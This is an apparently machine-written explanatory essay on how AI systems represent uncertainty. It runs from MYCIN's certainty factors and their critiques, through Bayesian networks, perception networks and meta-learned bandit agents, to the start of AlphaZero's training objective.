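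| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty members | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, which is better evidence that it matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. It was more selective than the physicians who had treated the patients, who covered every organism partly by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs. Yu and colleagues credit MYCIN's performance to its detailed, current medical knowledge and to the fact that a program does not forget rare diseases. They do not mention certainty factors among the reasons.

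In 1979, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact factors mattered. Buchanan and Shortliffe report that they reran the ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. When they rounded to multiples of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases, but the recommended drugs never changed. When they rounded to thirds, the list changed in five cases and the drugs in one. Even with 0.5 and 1 as the only positive factors, the drugs changed in only three cases.

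The main reasons are that chains of rules were short, a single rule often settled a conclusion, and one drug can kill many kinds of organism. According to a University of Texas course page on sensitivity analysis, MYCIN also "plays it safe" by treating for every organism with a factor above 0.2. Small errors therefore mattered most near that threshold. In a 1976 message, Clancey objected that Victor Yu's meningitis rules used factors as small as 0.05, which had to add up to more than 0.2 before they had any effect. He doubted that an expert could assign such numbers without considering which other rules might apply. Yu replied that the findings were independent and denied that the meningitis rules were insensitive to their factors.

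These tests evaluated the advice and left open whether the certainty factors measured uncertainty well. A factor of 0.8 does not indicate how often a conclusion will be true, so nobody could check its calibration directly. The factors worked as a guide to action within the program, but they reflected more than how likely each organism was. Buchanan and Shortliffe explain that the rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics, so the number partly reflected the danger of missing it. A factor of 0.2 could mean either a small but well-established effect or an association that the rule's author was unsure about.

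### The hidden assumptions

Adams showed that the combining rule follows from probability theory if the pieces of evidence are independent both among all patients and among patients without the disease. The corresponding rule for evidence against a hypothesis requires independence among patients with the disease. These conditions are hard to meet together. In the example that starts at 20%, the first finding alone raises the probability to 68%, and the second alone would raise it to 60%. If the findings are independent both among all patients and among those with the disease, the probability given both is 0.68 × 0.60 / 0.20, or 204%, which is impossible. MYCIN let experts choose their numbers freely, which risked contradictions of this kind.

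Certainty factors can also rank hypotheses wrongly. In an example from Adams, evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and of another from 20% to 80%. The first gets a factor of 0.5 and the second gets 0.75, so the less likely hypothesis scores higher. This did little harm in MYCIN because the program recommended treatment for a group of leading candidates. Buchanan and Shortliffe concede that they would have had reason to doubt the method if MYCIN had needed to pick the single best diagnosis.

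Adams accepted that MYCIN worked and suggested that it did so because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. Shortliffe had made several of the same criticisms in an internal memo in January 1976, and favored considering a version that used prior probabilities. The team never built it, partly for lack of time but mostly because the program already performed well.

Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, also showed that under the original definition, the order of the findings can change the result. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 40%, and one finding has a factor of 0.7 and another has a factor of −0.5. Applying the positive finding first gives a final probability of 41%, while applying the negative one first gives 76%. MYCIN's combining rules did not depend on the order, so its factors could not exactly match the definition.

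Heckerman instead kept the properties that the builders wanted and looked for probabilistic quantities that had them. All the solutions are functions of the likelihood ratio λ, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For supporting evidence, this definition gives MYCIN's combining rule exactly:

CF = (λ − 1) / λ

A factor of 0.6 then stands for a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and 0.5 for a ratio of 2. Under Bayes' rule, ratios from independent evidence multiply, giving 5, which corresponds to a factor of 0.8. MYCIN had in effect been multiplying likelihood ratios. However, a ratio of 5 raises the probability of a hypothesis from 20% to only 56%, while under the original definition a factor of 0.8 raised it to 84%. An expert asked only how strongly a finding confirmed a disease could not know which meaning applied.

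This interpretation requires the evidence to be independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The second condition usually fails if there are more than two possibilities. Heckerman's encyclopedia article gives the example of identifying an aircraft from its speed, size and heat. These clues might be independent for any one type of aircraft. But "not a fighter" covers everything from light aircraft to airliners, and within that mixture a slow plane is more likely to be small. MYCIN's builders had wanted to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of naive Bayes, but their method turned out to need stronger assumptions.

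### Bayesian networks and the dispute over probability

During the 1980s, researchers debated whether AI needed alternatives to probability. Peter Cheeseman's paper *In Defense of Probability* (1985) argued that it did not. Cheeseman thought many critics wrongly took probabilities to be frequencies, which would rule out using them in cases without statistics. If probabilities measure degrees of belief instead, an expert can state them without a large body of data. Supporters also cited the physicist R. T. Cox, who had derived the axioms of probability from a few intuitive requirements for any measure of belief.

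Judea Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) examined what goes wrong when programs treat uncertain rules like logical ones. A logical rule holds regardless of how we learned that its condition is true or what else we know, but an uncertain rule often depends on both. Heckerman's article illustrates this with Mr. Holmes, whose two neighbors telephone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. The calls make a burglary more likely. Holmes then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. The news makes it more likely that the alarm really rang but less likely that there was a burglary. The rule "if alarm, then burglary" raises the probability of burglary in both cases.

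A Bayesian network, which Heckerman calls a belief network, handles this correctly. Its builder draws arrows from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from the alarm to each neighbor's call, and from earthquake to the newscast. The builder then specifies only the probability of each variable given the variables that point to it. With the probabilities in Heckerman's article, the two calls raise the chance of a burglary from 0.01% to 0.16%. After the newscast, the chance that the alarm rang rises from 17% to 73%, while the chance of a burglary falls to 0.06%.

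The network also resolves much of the builders' original objection. Six yes-or-no variables normally require 63 probabilities, but this network needs only 12, because each missing arrow represents an independence that the network's builder considers realistic. Experts can also give the probability of a symptom given a disease, which Heckerman reports they find easier than judging the disease from the symptom. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes Pathfinder, a program based on probability and decision theory that helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. Shortliffe also came to see promise in this approach and co-wrote *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* with Heckerman.

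MYCIN's builders had defended certainty factors on practical grounds. Buchanan and Shortliffe wrote that they were trying to build a program that made good decisions and that physicians could understand, not to model how physicians think or ought to think. Some of the team preferred to ask experts for one number per rule, even if a sounder method would have used two or more. Jan Aikins, another member, argued in 1976 that it would be better to add medical knowledge than to spend time finding the "right" factors, especially since specialists elsewhere would probably disagree with the numbers. Clancey and Cooper's results support that view for the ten cases they tested. John Fox, of Cancer Research UK, later argued that traditional probability could not meet all the demands of fields such as medicine, and proposed a model based on logical argument.

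MYCIN shows that a program can give expert-level advice in a narrow field with a flawed method for handling uncertainty, at least when mistakes in the numbers rarely change the decision. People wrote its rules and set their certainty factors, so it is not evidence that a system can learn to handle uncertainty. It also did not show that the method would work in other fields, and Adams warned in 1976 that in many of them it could not. The theory behind that warning was much older than MYCIN, but Adams and Heckerman applied it to certainty factors only after the program was working.

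## Perception networks trained only on right answers

MYCIN's builders supplied its certainty factors by hand, but animals seem to learn to handle uncertainty without such help. In the talk *The Inevitability of Probability*, Ma (2015) pointed out that animals perform almost as well as possible in many perceptual tasks, although they usually get little feedback and it rarely includes probabilities. Orhan and Ma tested whether ordinary neural networks could do the same.

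### Combining two noisy readings

Suppose someone judges an object's position by sight and by touch. Sight puts it at 10 cm, with an error whose standard deviation is 1 cm. Touch puts it at 16 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and every position was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate weights each reading by its reliability, which is 1 divided by its variance:

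Weight of sight = (1/σ²_sight) / (1/σ²_sight + 1/σ²_touch)

The reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch gets 0.2, and the estimate is 11.2 cm. The posterior variance is 1/1.25, or 0.8, so the standard deviation is 0.89 cm. The Kalman filter also weights by reliability when it corrects its estimates. Weighting the two readings equally would give an estimate of 13 cm with a standard deviation of 1.12 cm, which is 25% above the minimum and worse than using sight alone.

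A good perceptual system has to judge the reliability of each reading as it arrives, rather than rely on fixed weights, because reliability changes. In the dark, for example, touch may deserve most of the weight.

### Seven main tasks and one kind of network

The networks received readings from simulated sensory neurons. Each neuron has a preferred position and fires most when the object is there, but its number of spikes varies randomly from trial to trial. Orhan and Ma controlled reliability with a gain, a number that multiplies the average response of every neuron in a group. Higher gain produces more spikes, and the variance of a reading is inversely proportional to the total number of spikes it is based on.

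If every position is equally likely, the best estimate is therefore the average preferred position of all the spikes from both groups. If sight produces 40 spikes that average 10 cm and touch produces 10 spikes that average 16 cm, the estimate is 11.2 cm, as before. The more reliable reading counts for more because it contributes more spikes. But to compute this average, a network still has to learn to divide by the total number of spikes, which its units cannot do directly.

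| Task | What the network had to report |
|---|---|
| Cue combination | The position indicated by two noisy readings |
| Coordinate transformation | An object's position relative to the head, from its position relative to the eye and the position of the eye |
| Kalman filtering | The current value of a drifting quantity |
| Causal inference | Whether two readings come from the same source |
| Binary categorization | Which of two overlapping classes a tilted pattern belongs to |
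| Stimulus demixing | Which of four sources, such as odors, are present in a mixture |
| Visual search | Whether a target is among four items |

Two more tasks, which tested for hidden uncertainty, brought the total to nine. In the main experiments, the networks had 200 hidden units between input and output. Kalman filtering requires memory, so for that task the researchers used a recurrent network, which feeds its activity at each moment back in at the next. After each trial, a network received only the true value or the correct label. Training minimized squared error for values and log loss for labels.

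### How close the networks came to the optimum

Orhan and Ma compared each network with an optimal observer, which applies Bayes' rule with full knowledge of how the inputs arise, and with a heuristic that ignores differences in reliability. In cue combination, the heuristic made the best possible estimate from each reading separately, then averaged the two estimates with equal weight. The trained networks came close to the optimal observer in all seven main tasks, while the heuristic did much worse wherever reliability mattered. Reliability does not matter in coordinate transformation, because the best answer is always the sum of the two positions.

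Training the hidden units was necessary. When the hidden units kept random weights and only the output was trained, the error in cue combination was more than double the optimum.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on only two combinations of gains, 5 with 5 and 25 with 25, then tested it on all 25 combinations of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. After just 50 training examples, its error was 10.9% above optimal. This figure alone does not show that the network took reliability into account, because a rough calculation from the formula above gives an error about 9% above optimal for always weighting the two readings equally. Equal weighting comes that close because the two reliabilities are fairly similar in most of the combinations.

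The better evidence comes from trials with conflicting readings. The researchers presented slightly different positions to the two groups of neurons and worked out from the network's answer how much weight each had received. The weights shifted correctly as the ratio of the gains went from one fifth to five. The training examples included no conflicting readings or unequal gains, so equal weighting would have worked almost perfectly during training. Orhan and Ma attribute the network's success partly to the task, in which the best answer stays the same if both gains rise together, and partly to how this kind of network happens to behave outside its training examples.

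They also trained a network on the same sequence of binary categorization trials that a monkey had received. With its learning rate fitted to the monkey's results, the network reproduced the monkey's learning curve, and the way its decisions depended on noise changed in the same two stages. But it could not learn as fast as six human volunteers. The experimenters had told the volunteers about the task and shown them examples from each class.

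### A test for hidden uncertainty

In the position tasks, squared error does not reward a network for keeping the width of the posterior. Kalman filtering still requires it, because the right correction at each step depends on how uncertain the previous estimate was. Orhan and Ma designed a separate test for cue combination and coordinate transformation.

The researchers froze the weights of a trained network's hidden layer, connected it to a new network that also received a third reading, and trained the rest of the new network to combine all three. Suppose the first two readings together indicate 11.2 cm, and the third indicates 14 cm with a variance of 1.6. If the combined variance of the first two is 0.8, they should get two thirds of the weight, and the answer is 12.1 cm. If it is 3.2, they should get one third, and the answer is 13.1 cm. The new network received the first two readings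 only through the frozen layer, so it could weight them correctly only if that layer had retained information about their combined variance.

The combined networks came close to optimal even when the frozen layer had been trained on coordinate transformation, where the best answer does not depend on reliability. They also did so when the original training minimized absolute error instead of squared error.

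Like a successful probe, this result shows that the width is available but does not show that the original network used it. The test may also be easy to pass. Orhan and Ma expect the same result in many networks, because even a modest number of random combinations of the inputs preserves most of the inputs' information.

### How sparse activity encodes the width

An object's position doesn't depend on whether the reading of it is sharp or blurred, so the network's estimate must not grow just because the inputs are stronger. That estimate is a weighted sum of the hidden units' activity. The trained networks kept the sum from growing by using mostly negative weights from the inputs to the hidden units and mostly positive biases, which are constants added to each unit's input.

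| Hidden unit | Bias | Input at gain 1 | Activity at gain 1 | Activity at gain 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 4 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 8 | 8 |

When the gain rises from 1 to 5, the stronger negative inputs silence three of the units, while the fourth responds more strongly. Total activity stays the same but becomes sparser, with fewer units accounting for it. Sparse activity therefore indicates a narrow posterior. In the coordinate transformation network, input strength correlated with the sparsity of hidden activity (0.81) but not significantly with its average level (0.09).

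Networks trained on other tasks encoded uncertainty differently. In causal inference, more reliable readings should push the output closer to 0 or 1, so the signal to the output unit has to grow with the gain. Average activity carried most of the information about uncertainty in this task, and sparsity carried little.

The code also depends on how the output unit reads the hidden layer. When Orhan and Ma divided the output by total hidden activity, the width of the posterior appeared in average activity instead of sparsity, even in the position tasks. In Nature Communications' *Peer Review File*, one reviewer asked whether the analysis still meant much, since nobody knows which readout a brain uses. Orhan and Ma replied that neuroscientists commonly assume a plain weighted sum. That reply is reasonable for a prediction about brains, but the result means researchers cannot look for one universal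 signature of uncertainty in networks.

### How much the loss already explains

As in the coin drawer example, the loss itself pushes a network's outputs toward the Bayesian answers. Another reviewer in the Nature Communications review file called the contribution "relatively incremental" and thought it would not surprise most people who work with neural networks.

Orhan and Ma accept that their networks' ability to approximate the posterior mean is unsurprising, but they argue that general theorems do not predict such good results from small networks trained on few examples. When the input was ten times larger, their networks needed at most about 3.6 times as many hidden units, whereas most earlier hand-designed networks would have needed at least a hundred times as many. They attribute this efficiency to their tasks, whose solutions are smooth functions of a few simple sums of the inputs,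 so their results are weaker evidence about problems without that structure.

### Separate priors and likelihoods

A network can also behave almost optimally by learning a good response to each kind of input, without any separate prior or likelihood. In 2009, Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian proposed a criterion called Bayesian transfer for distinguishing such a system from one that stores the prior and the likelihood separately. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are we really Bayesian?* that a system that has learned its responses by trial and error must relearn them when part of the task changes. A system that stores the prior and the likelihood separately can replace one, keep the other and perform well immediately. *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* compares learning responses by trial and error to a look-up table.

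Orhan and Ma describe their tests with new gains as a limited form of Bayesian transfer. In six of the seven main tasks, the new gains lay within the range the networks had trained on. In the seventh, binary categorization, the networks trained at one high gain and were tested at lower ones. Orhan and Ma did not test a change of prior, which would be harder. A network without memory would keep applying the old prior until someone retrained it, as with the refilled coin drawer. They also concede that even changing the target in visual search, or the number of other items, would require complete retraining.

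People do not fully meet the criterion either, and like artificial networks, they come closest to it within the range of their experience. Lin and colleagues asked volunteers to catch a coin thrown into a pond, using five splashes as clues. The volunteers first learned how accurate the thrower was, which gave them a prior, and then faced a new combination of thrower and splashes. The researchers divided the change in how much the volunteers relied on the splashes by the change that Bayes' rule predicted from each person's own estimates of the uncertainties, so full transfer would score 1. In the first experiment, typical scores were about 0.5. In the second, which had a larger sample, the median was 0.84 when the spread of the new splashes lay between spreads the volunteers had trained on, and 0.40 when it lay outside them.

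Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, argue that optimal behavior on a single task cannot show that a system represents probabilities, because any sufficiently flexible network can learn the optimal response. They cite Orhan and Ma's paper in support. They propose a stricter test, which is to teach a system a new task when its uncertainty is low and test it when its uncertainty is high. Suppose the system learns from sharp readings that a payoff equals the square of a position. For a blurred reading with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the expected payoff is 3² + 2², or 13. A system that squares its best guess would output 9. The three-reading test was easier in this respect, because the researchers trained the new parts of the network on the same task they used for testing.

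### Uncertainty or signal strength

The hidden layer may also have represented something simpler than uncertainty. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, warn that neurons that seem to encode uncertainty about a pattern's tilt may instead encode its contrast, since low contrast makes the tilt harder to judge. They recommend checking whether the signal still follows uncertainty when contrast is fixed.

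In Orhan and Ma's main experiments, gain controlled both the strength of the input and the width of the posterior, so sparsity could have encoded either one. A layer that recorded only signal strength could therefore have passed the three-reading test. Orhan and Ma tried two other ways for stimulus quality to affect the input neurons, and the networks again came close to optimal, but they analyzed sparsity only for gain. After a reviewer objected, they softened a claim that their approach works regardless of how the inputs encode reliability.

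The test that Lippl and colleagues call source invariance would address this by checking whether different causes of uncertainty, such as darkness and fog, produce the same internal signal when they make a system equally unsure. The evidence from brains is also incomplete. Lippl and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which the variability of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex reflected several sources of noise, but it did not measure behavior, so it could not show whether the monkeys used that information.

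Large networks trained for other purposes do not always weight their inputs by reliability. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine language models to estimate quantities from text, images or both. (Julian Ma is not the Ma who worked with Orhan.) In one task, the models judged the straight-line distance between the two ends of a winding path. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect with only the text and much worse with only the image. Given both, it should have nearly ignored the image but gave it too much weight. Meta's Llama-4 Maverick, by contrast, did better with both inputs than a reliability-weighted average of its separate answers. In a line-length task, several models relied less on the images after the researchers blurred them.

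One likely reason for the difference is the form of the inputs. In Orhan and Ma's networks, a more reliable reading arrives as more spikes, so pooling the spikes automatically gives it more weight. Text and images have no such common unit, so a language model has to infer from their content which is more reliable.

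## Agents trained by reward to choose between slot machines

Orhan and Ma's networks received the right answer after every trial. A player choosing between two slot machines gets less feedback, because each pull shows only what the chosen machine paid. Statisticians call this problem a two-armed bandit, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine.

Suppose each of two slot machines pays $1 with a fixed probability unknown to the player, and otherwise pays nothing. Playing the machine with the better record earns more on average now (exploitation), but playing the other may show that it is better (exploration). *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) describes the same conflict in medicine. Doctors want to find the best treatment and to treat the patients in the trial well, but finding the best treatment means giving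 some patients a worse one. In simulated trials, bandit methods gave more patients the better treatment but had less statistical power to show which one it was.

### Why the less-tried arm can be the better pull

Suppose one arm has paid on 1 of 2 pulls and the other on 10 of 19. If every payoff rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the chance of a win on the next pull is, by Bayes' rule, (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2). That is 2/4, or 0.50, for the first arm and 11/21, or 0.524, for the second. With one pull left, the player should choose the second arm.

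With two pulls left, the player should start with the first arm. A win would raise its estimate from 0.50 to 0.60, and the player would pull it again. A loss would lower its estimate to 0.40, and the player would switch to the well-tried arm, whose estimate is 0.524. The expected winnings are 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.524, or $1.062. Starting with the well-tried arm earns only $1.048 on average, because one more result would move its estimate to 0.545 or 0.50, and the player would have no reason to switch in either case. Starting with the first arm therefore earns an average of 2.4 cents less on the first pull but 3.8 cents more on the second.

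### The Gittins index

For longer games, this kind of calculation soon becomes enormous. In 1974, John Gittins and David Jones showed how to avoid most of it. Their method gives each arm a number, now called the Gittins index, that depends only on that arm's record and on the discount factor, which sets how much future winnings count. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar on the next pull is worth 90 cents now. Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, note that this is equivalent to a 10% chance that the game ends after each pull.

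The table combines indices that Katehakis and Derman published for this discount factor with two from Roemer's lecture notes, *Explore Vs. Exploit* (2025).

| Record | Estimated payoff | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 win, 1 loss | 0.500 | 0.635 |
| 9 wins, 9 losses | 0.500 | 0.537 |
| 9 wins, 8 losses | 0.526 | 0.565 |
| 9 wins, 6 losses | 0.588 | 0.630 |
| 29 wins, 19 losses | 0.600 | 0.616 |

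The arm with 10 wins and 9 losses is not in either table, but its index must be above the 9–9 arm's 0.537, because it has one more win and a win raises the index. It must also be below the 9–8 arm's 0.565, because its estimate is slightly lower and based on more pulls. Edwards (2019) explains in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* that both lower the index. The less-tried arm has an index of 0.635, so it is the better one to pull. Its index is also higher than that of an arm with 29 wins in 48 pulls.

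The index compares the uncertain arm with a third machine whose payoff rate is known exactly. The player can try the uncertain arm first and switch to the known machine at any time. Goodman (2009), in *Lecture 5*, defines the index as the known rate at which the player is indifferent between starting with either machine. The 1–1 arm is worth trying unless the known machine pays more than 63.5% of the time. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit with a Continuous Payoff* (October 2026) describes the same number as the highest price worth paying for further play.

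The index is higher than the estimated payoff because the player can quit. Suppose the player pulls the 1–1 arm once, then gives it up after a loss or keeps it forever after a win. With later pulls discounted, the player makes an average of 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 pulls and wins 0.5 + 0.5 × 9 × 0.60 = 3.2 times. That is a win rate of 58%, because most of the pulls come after a win has raised the estimate to 60%. The best plan for quitting raises the rate to 63.5%, which is the index.

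Exploration is more valuable to a more patient player. According to Villar and colleagues, the index of the 1–1 arm is 0.536 with a discount factor of 0.5 and 0.784 with a factor of 0.99. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) proves that, for normally distributed beliefs, a very patient player's index amounts to the highest average payoff still plausible for the arm.

Always pulling the arm with the highest index maximizes expected discounted winnings if the arms are independent and change only when played, and the game has no fixed end. In a game of known length, this strategy is only a good approximation of the best one. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) proves that a version adapted to such games has nearly the lowest possible regret when payoffs are normally distributed.

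### Training one network on many machines

A neural network can learn to play bandits without a formula for the index or for Bayes' rule. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe a method called memory-based meta-learning, which works as follows:

1. A program draws a new pair of machines at random, for example by choosing each payoff rate uniformly between 0 and 1. The network never sees these rates.
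2. The program resets the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
3. The network plays an episode of, say, 20 pulls. At each step it takes in its last choice, the payoff and its memory from the step before, and it produces a new choice and a new memory.
4. After a batch of episodes, the program adjusts the weights to increase total reward, and the process starts again with new machines.

The weights stay fixed within an episode, so the network has to keep anything it learns about the current pair of machines in its memory. Because the machines change every episode, the weights can store only what is useful across all machines, such as how to respond to a run of losses. After training, the engineers can freeze the weights, and the network still adapts to each new pair.

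### Why this training approximates the best strategy

Ortega and colleagues begin with a network that only predicts outcomes, such as the next toss of a coin whose bias changes from episode to episode. As in the coin drawer example, the network minimizes log loss by outputting the posterior predictive. Memory adds an updating rule, because to predict well after every toss, the network must retain all the information from past tosses that affects the next prediction. Statisticians call this information a sufficient statistic.

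To predict the next toss of a coin with a fixed unknown bias, an ideal predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 different sequences but only 11 different numbers of heads, so the predictor can treat many histories as the same. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 episodes of ten tosses. When they plotted its memory in two dimensions, the states formed a grid much like a diagram of the possible counts.

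Training by reward adjusts a network to maximize total reward averaged over randomly drawn machines. A Bayes-optimal player whose prior is the distribution of the training machines by definition maximizes the same average. A network that reaches the maximum therefore explores exactly as much as is worthwhile. It needs no separate reward for exploration, because a pull that costs 2.4 cents now and gains 3.8 cents later already raises the total.

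Training the network is difficult in practice because nobody has the best choices to show it, and its experience depends on its own choices. It therefore has to gather experience and improve its strategy at the same time. In the procedure that Ortega and colleagues outline, the network starts by choosing at random and gradually settles on the choices with the highest expected reward.

During training, the program has access to which arm is better, so it could train the network to imitate an expert who always pulls that arm, instead of training it by reward. The network would then learn to pull each arm with a probability equal to the chance that the arm is the better one, a strategy called Thompson sampling. In the example with two arms, it would pull the less-tried arm 46.6% of the time, while a player following the Gittins index with a discount factor of 0.9 would always pull that arm.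 Ortega and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling is not Bayes-optimal.

The argument assumes that the network can represent the best strategy and that training finds it. Ortega and colleagues call the second assumption "very strong".

### Comparing trained networks with optimal players

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the argument on 14 tasks whose Bayes-optimal solutions they could compute exactly or approximate closely. In ten tasks, the network predicted the next observation, which was a coin toss, one of three categories or a number, depending on the task. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with win-or-lose payoffs and two with normally distributed payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The small recurrent networks had 32 memory cells for prediction and 256 for bandits.

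In the prediction tasks, the researchers trained the network with log loss to output probability distributions, and they chose the form of the answer, such as the mean and precision of a normal distribution. In the bandit tasks, the network's only feedback about the machines was reward, and it output the probability of pulling each arm, not an estimate of how often each arm pays. The bandit tasks are therefore the better test of whether a system can learn to act on uncertainty without being asked for probabilities. The researchers still supplied a prior indirectly by choosing the distribution from which the machines were drawn.

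Mikulik and colleagues tested prediction by giving the network and the Bayes-optimal predictor the same observations and measuring how far apart their distributions were. They compared expected rewards for bandits, because several strategies can be equally good. Across ten training runs for each task, the networks' behavior was "virtually indistinguishable" from that of the optimal agents. But comparing rewards can miss mistakes that reduce the reward only slightly. Choosing the wrong arm first with two pulls left in the earlier example costs only 1.4 cents.

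The bandit player treated as optimal used Gittins indices with a discount factor of 0.95. Because the episodes had a fixed end, its strategy was only close to the best possible one. The comparison therefore shows that the networks matched a very good strategy, but it could not detect small departures from the optimum.

Mikulik and colleagues also followed the networks during training. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently at first, then converged on the same near-optimal behavior. Their behavior improved at different times in different parts of the episode.

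Networks without memory, which saw only the last few steps, did much worse than networks with it. When the window was lengthened to cover the whole episode, they could almost fully solve some tasks, but on others their performance leveled off below that of the networks with memory.

### Whether the internal states match

Similar behavior can come from different internal processes, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' memories. A Bayes-optimal player of a win-or-lose bandit needs to remember only four numbers, the wins and losses for each of the two arms, while the network's memory held 512. The researchers asked whether each agent could simulate the other, meaning that one agent's states could be translated into the other's and still give the same outputs.

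Both agents received the same history of choices and payoffs, and the network's memory was reduced to its two to four main directions of variation. A small translator network then learned to convert one agent's state into the other's. The translation was tested on 500 new episodes. State similarity measured how close the translated states were to the real ones, and output similarity measured whether the second agent, starting from a translated state, produced the same output as the first.

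Translating from the network to the optimal agent worked well on both measures. In the other direction, the outputs sometimes differed noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but the network may store them as different states, and the counts alone don't determine which state a translator should produce.

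They also report that untrained networks often scored as well as trained ones on state similarity in the bandit tasks. A large recurrent network with random weights is likely to put every history in a different state, so a translator can recover the counts from it even though the network has learned nothing. The test of hidden uncertainty in Orhan and Ma's networks may have been easy to pass for a similar reason.

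This makes the successful direction of translation weaker evidence than it seems. If a translator can recover the counts from almost any large memory, and the trained network already behaves optimally, then applying the optimal rule to the recovered counts will reproduce the network's behavior. The reverse translation is a stricter test because it replaces the network's memory with a state built from the counts and lets the network's own weights produce the output. This test resembles experiments in which researchers edit activations, and its match was incomplete. The method may be partly responsible, since the researchers set all the remaining directions in the memory to their average values.

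### When the machines differ from those in training

Even an ideal network makes errors when the mix of machines changes, although these shrink as its memory takes in more outcomes. One of Mikulik and colleagues' coin tasks drew the chance of heads uniformly between 0 and 1, while another drew mostly low chances, with an average of one in six. An ideal network trained on the second task and then moved to the first would give another head a probability of 37.5% after two heads in two tosses, when the correct figure is 75%. After 16 heads in 20 tosses, it would give 65% instead of 77%.

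An explicit Bayesian program with the wrong prior would make the same mistakes, but its owner could replace the prior. The network would need retraining, so it would not meet the criterion of Bayesian transfer.

Other changes make the memory itself unreliable. If every training machine has a fixed payoff rate, the order of wins and losses does not matter, so training does not reward the network for tracking it. Suppose a machine used after training pays ten times and then breaks. After ten losses in a row, an agent that relies on counts still estimates a 50% chance of a win. Related machines can cause a similar problem. If one machine pays well exactly when another pays badly, an agent trained on independent machines will not use results from one to judge the other.

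When an episode runs longer than those in training, the network may enter memory states it has never been in before, and Ortega and colleagues warn that its accuracy in those states depends on how well it generalizes. Mikulik and colleagues' networks still performed well when episodes were only modestly longer, at 30 steps instead of 20. Ortega and colleagues' 2019 list of open problems includes how to design training tasks so that a network also performs well on other kinds of tasks.

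They also point out that training for the highest average reward ignores how widely the results vary, which makes strategies brittle when the training model is wrong. For example, a network trained in an imperfect simulator might explore the real world too boldly. One remedy they suggest is to adjust how often each kind of task appears in training, based on the network's performance, so that it learns to be more cautious.

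Meta-learning can occur even when nobody has designed a set of tasks. Ortega and colleagues consider a learner with finitely many memory states that trains on one endless stream of data. It must return to at least one of those states repeatedly. Each stretch between returns works like an episode with its own hidden conditions, so ordinary training can produce a learner that adapts within each stretch. The designers cannot easily control what such a system learns to adapt to, which Ortega and colleagues describe as an open problem in AI safety.

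Mikulik and colleagues hope that meta-learning can approximate Bayes-optimal agents even for tasks that nobody can model mathematically. In those tasks there is no optimal agent to compare the network with. The researchers' simulation test could still compare two trained networks, but agreement between them would not show that either was close to optimal.

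## Chess and Go networks judging positions they cannot solve

Chess and Go involve no chance once play begins, and both players can see the whole board, so the rules determine the result of every position under best play. In chess, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. For most positions, nobody can work out which is true. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10^47, and Go has far more.

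A player's uncertainty about the result under best play is therefore logical uncertainty, like uncertainty about an uncalculated digit of pi. Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty, because a perfect Bayesian who knew the rules would have to give "White can force a win" a probability of 0 or 1.

Real games add uncertainty about what imperfect players will do. White may win most games from a position that would be a draw with best play. Game-playing programs learn from games, so their estimates mix this uncertainty with uncertainty about the result of best play.

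### What AlphaZero's network learns to predict

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned from the rules and self-play. Its neural network has two outputs. One, the value v, estimates the expected result of the game, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The other gives each possible move a probability p.

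The program starts with random weights and plays itself, in the case of chess 44 million times. Before each move it runs a search of 800 simulated lines of play, then picks a move at random, in proportion to how often the search tried it. After the game ends with a result z, the training procedure adjusts the weights to lower this loss:

Loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k × (sum of squared weights)

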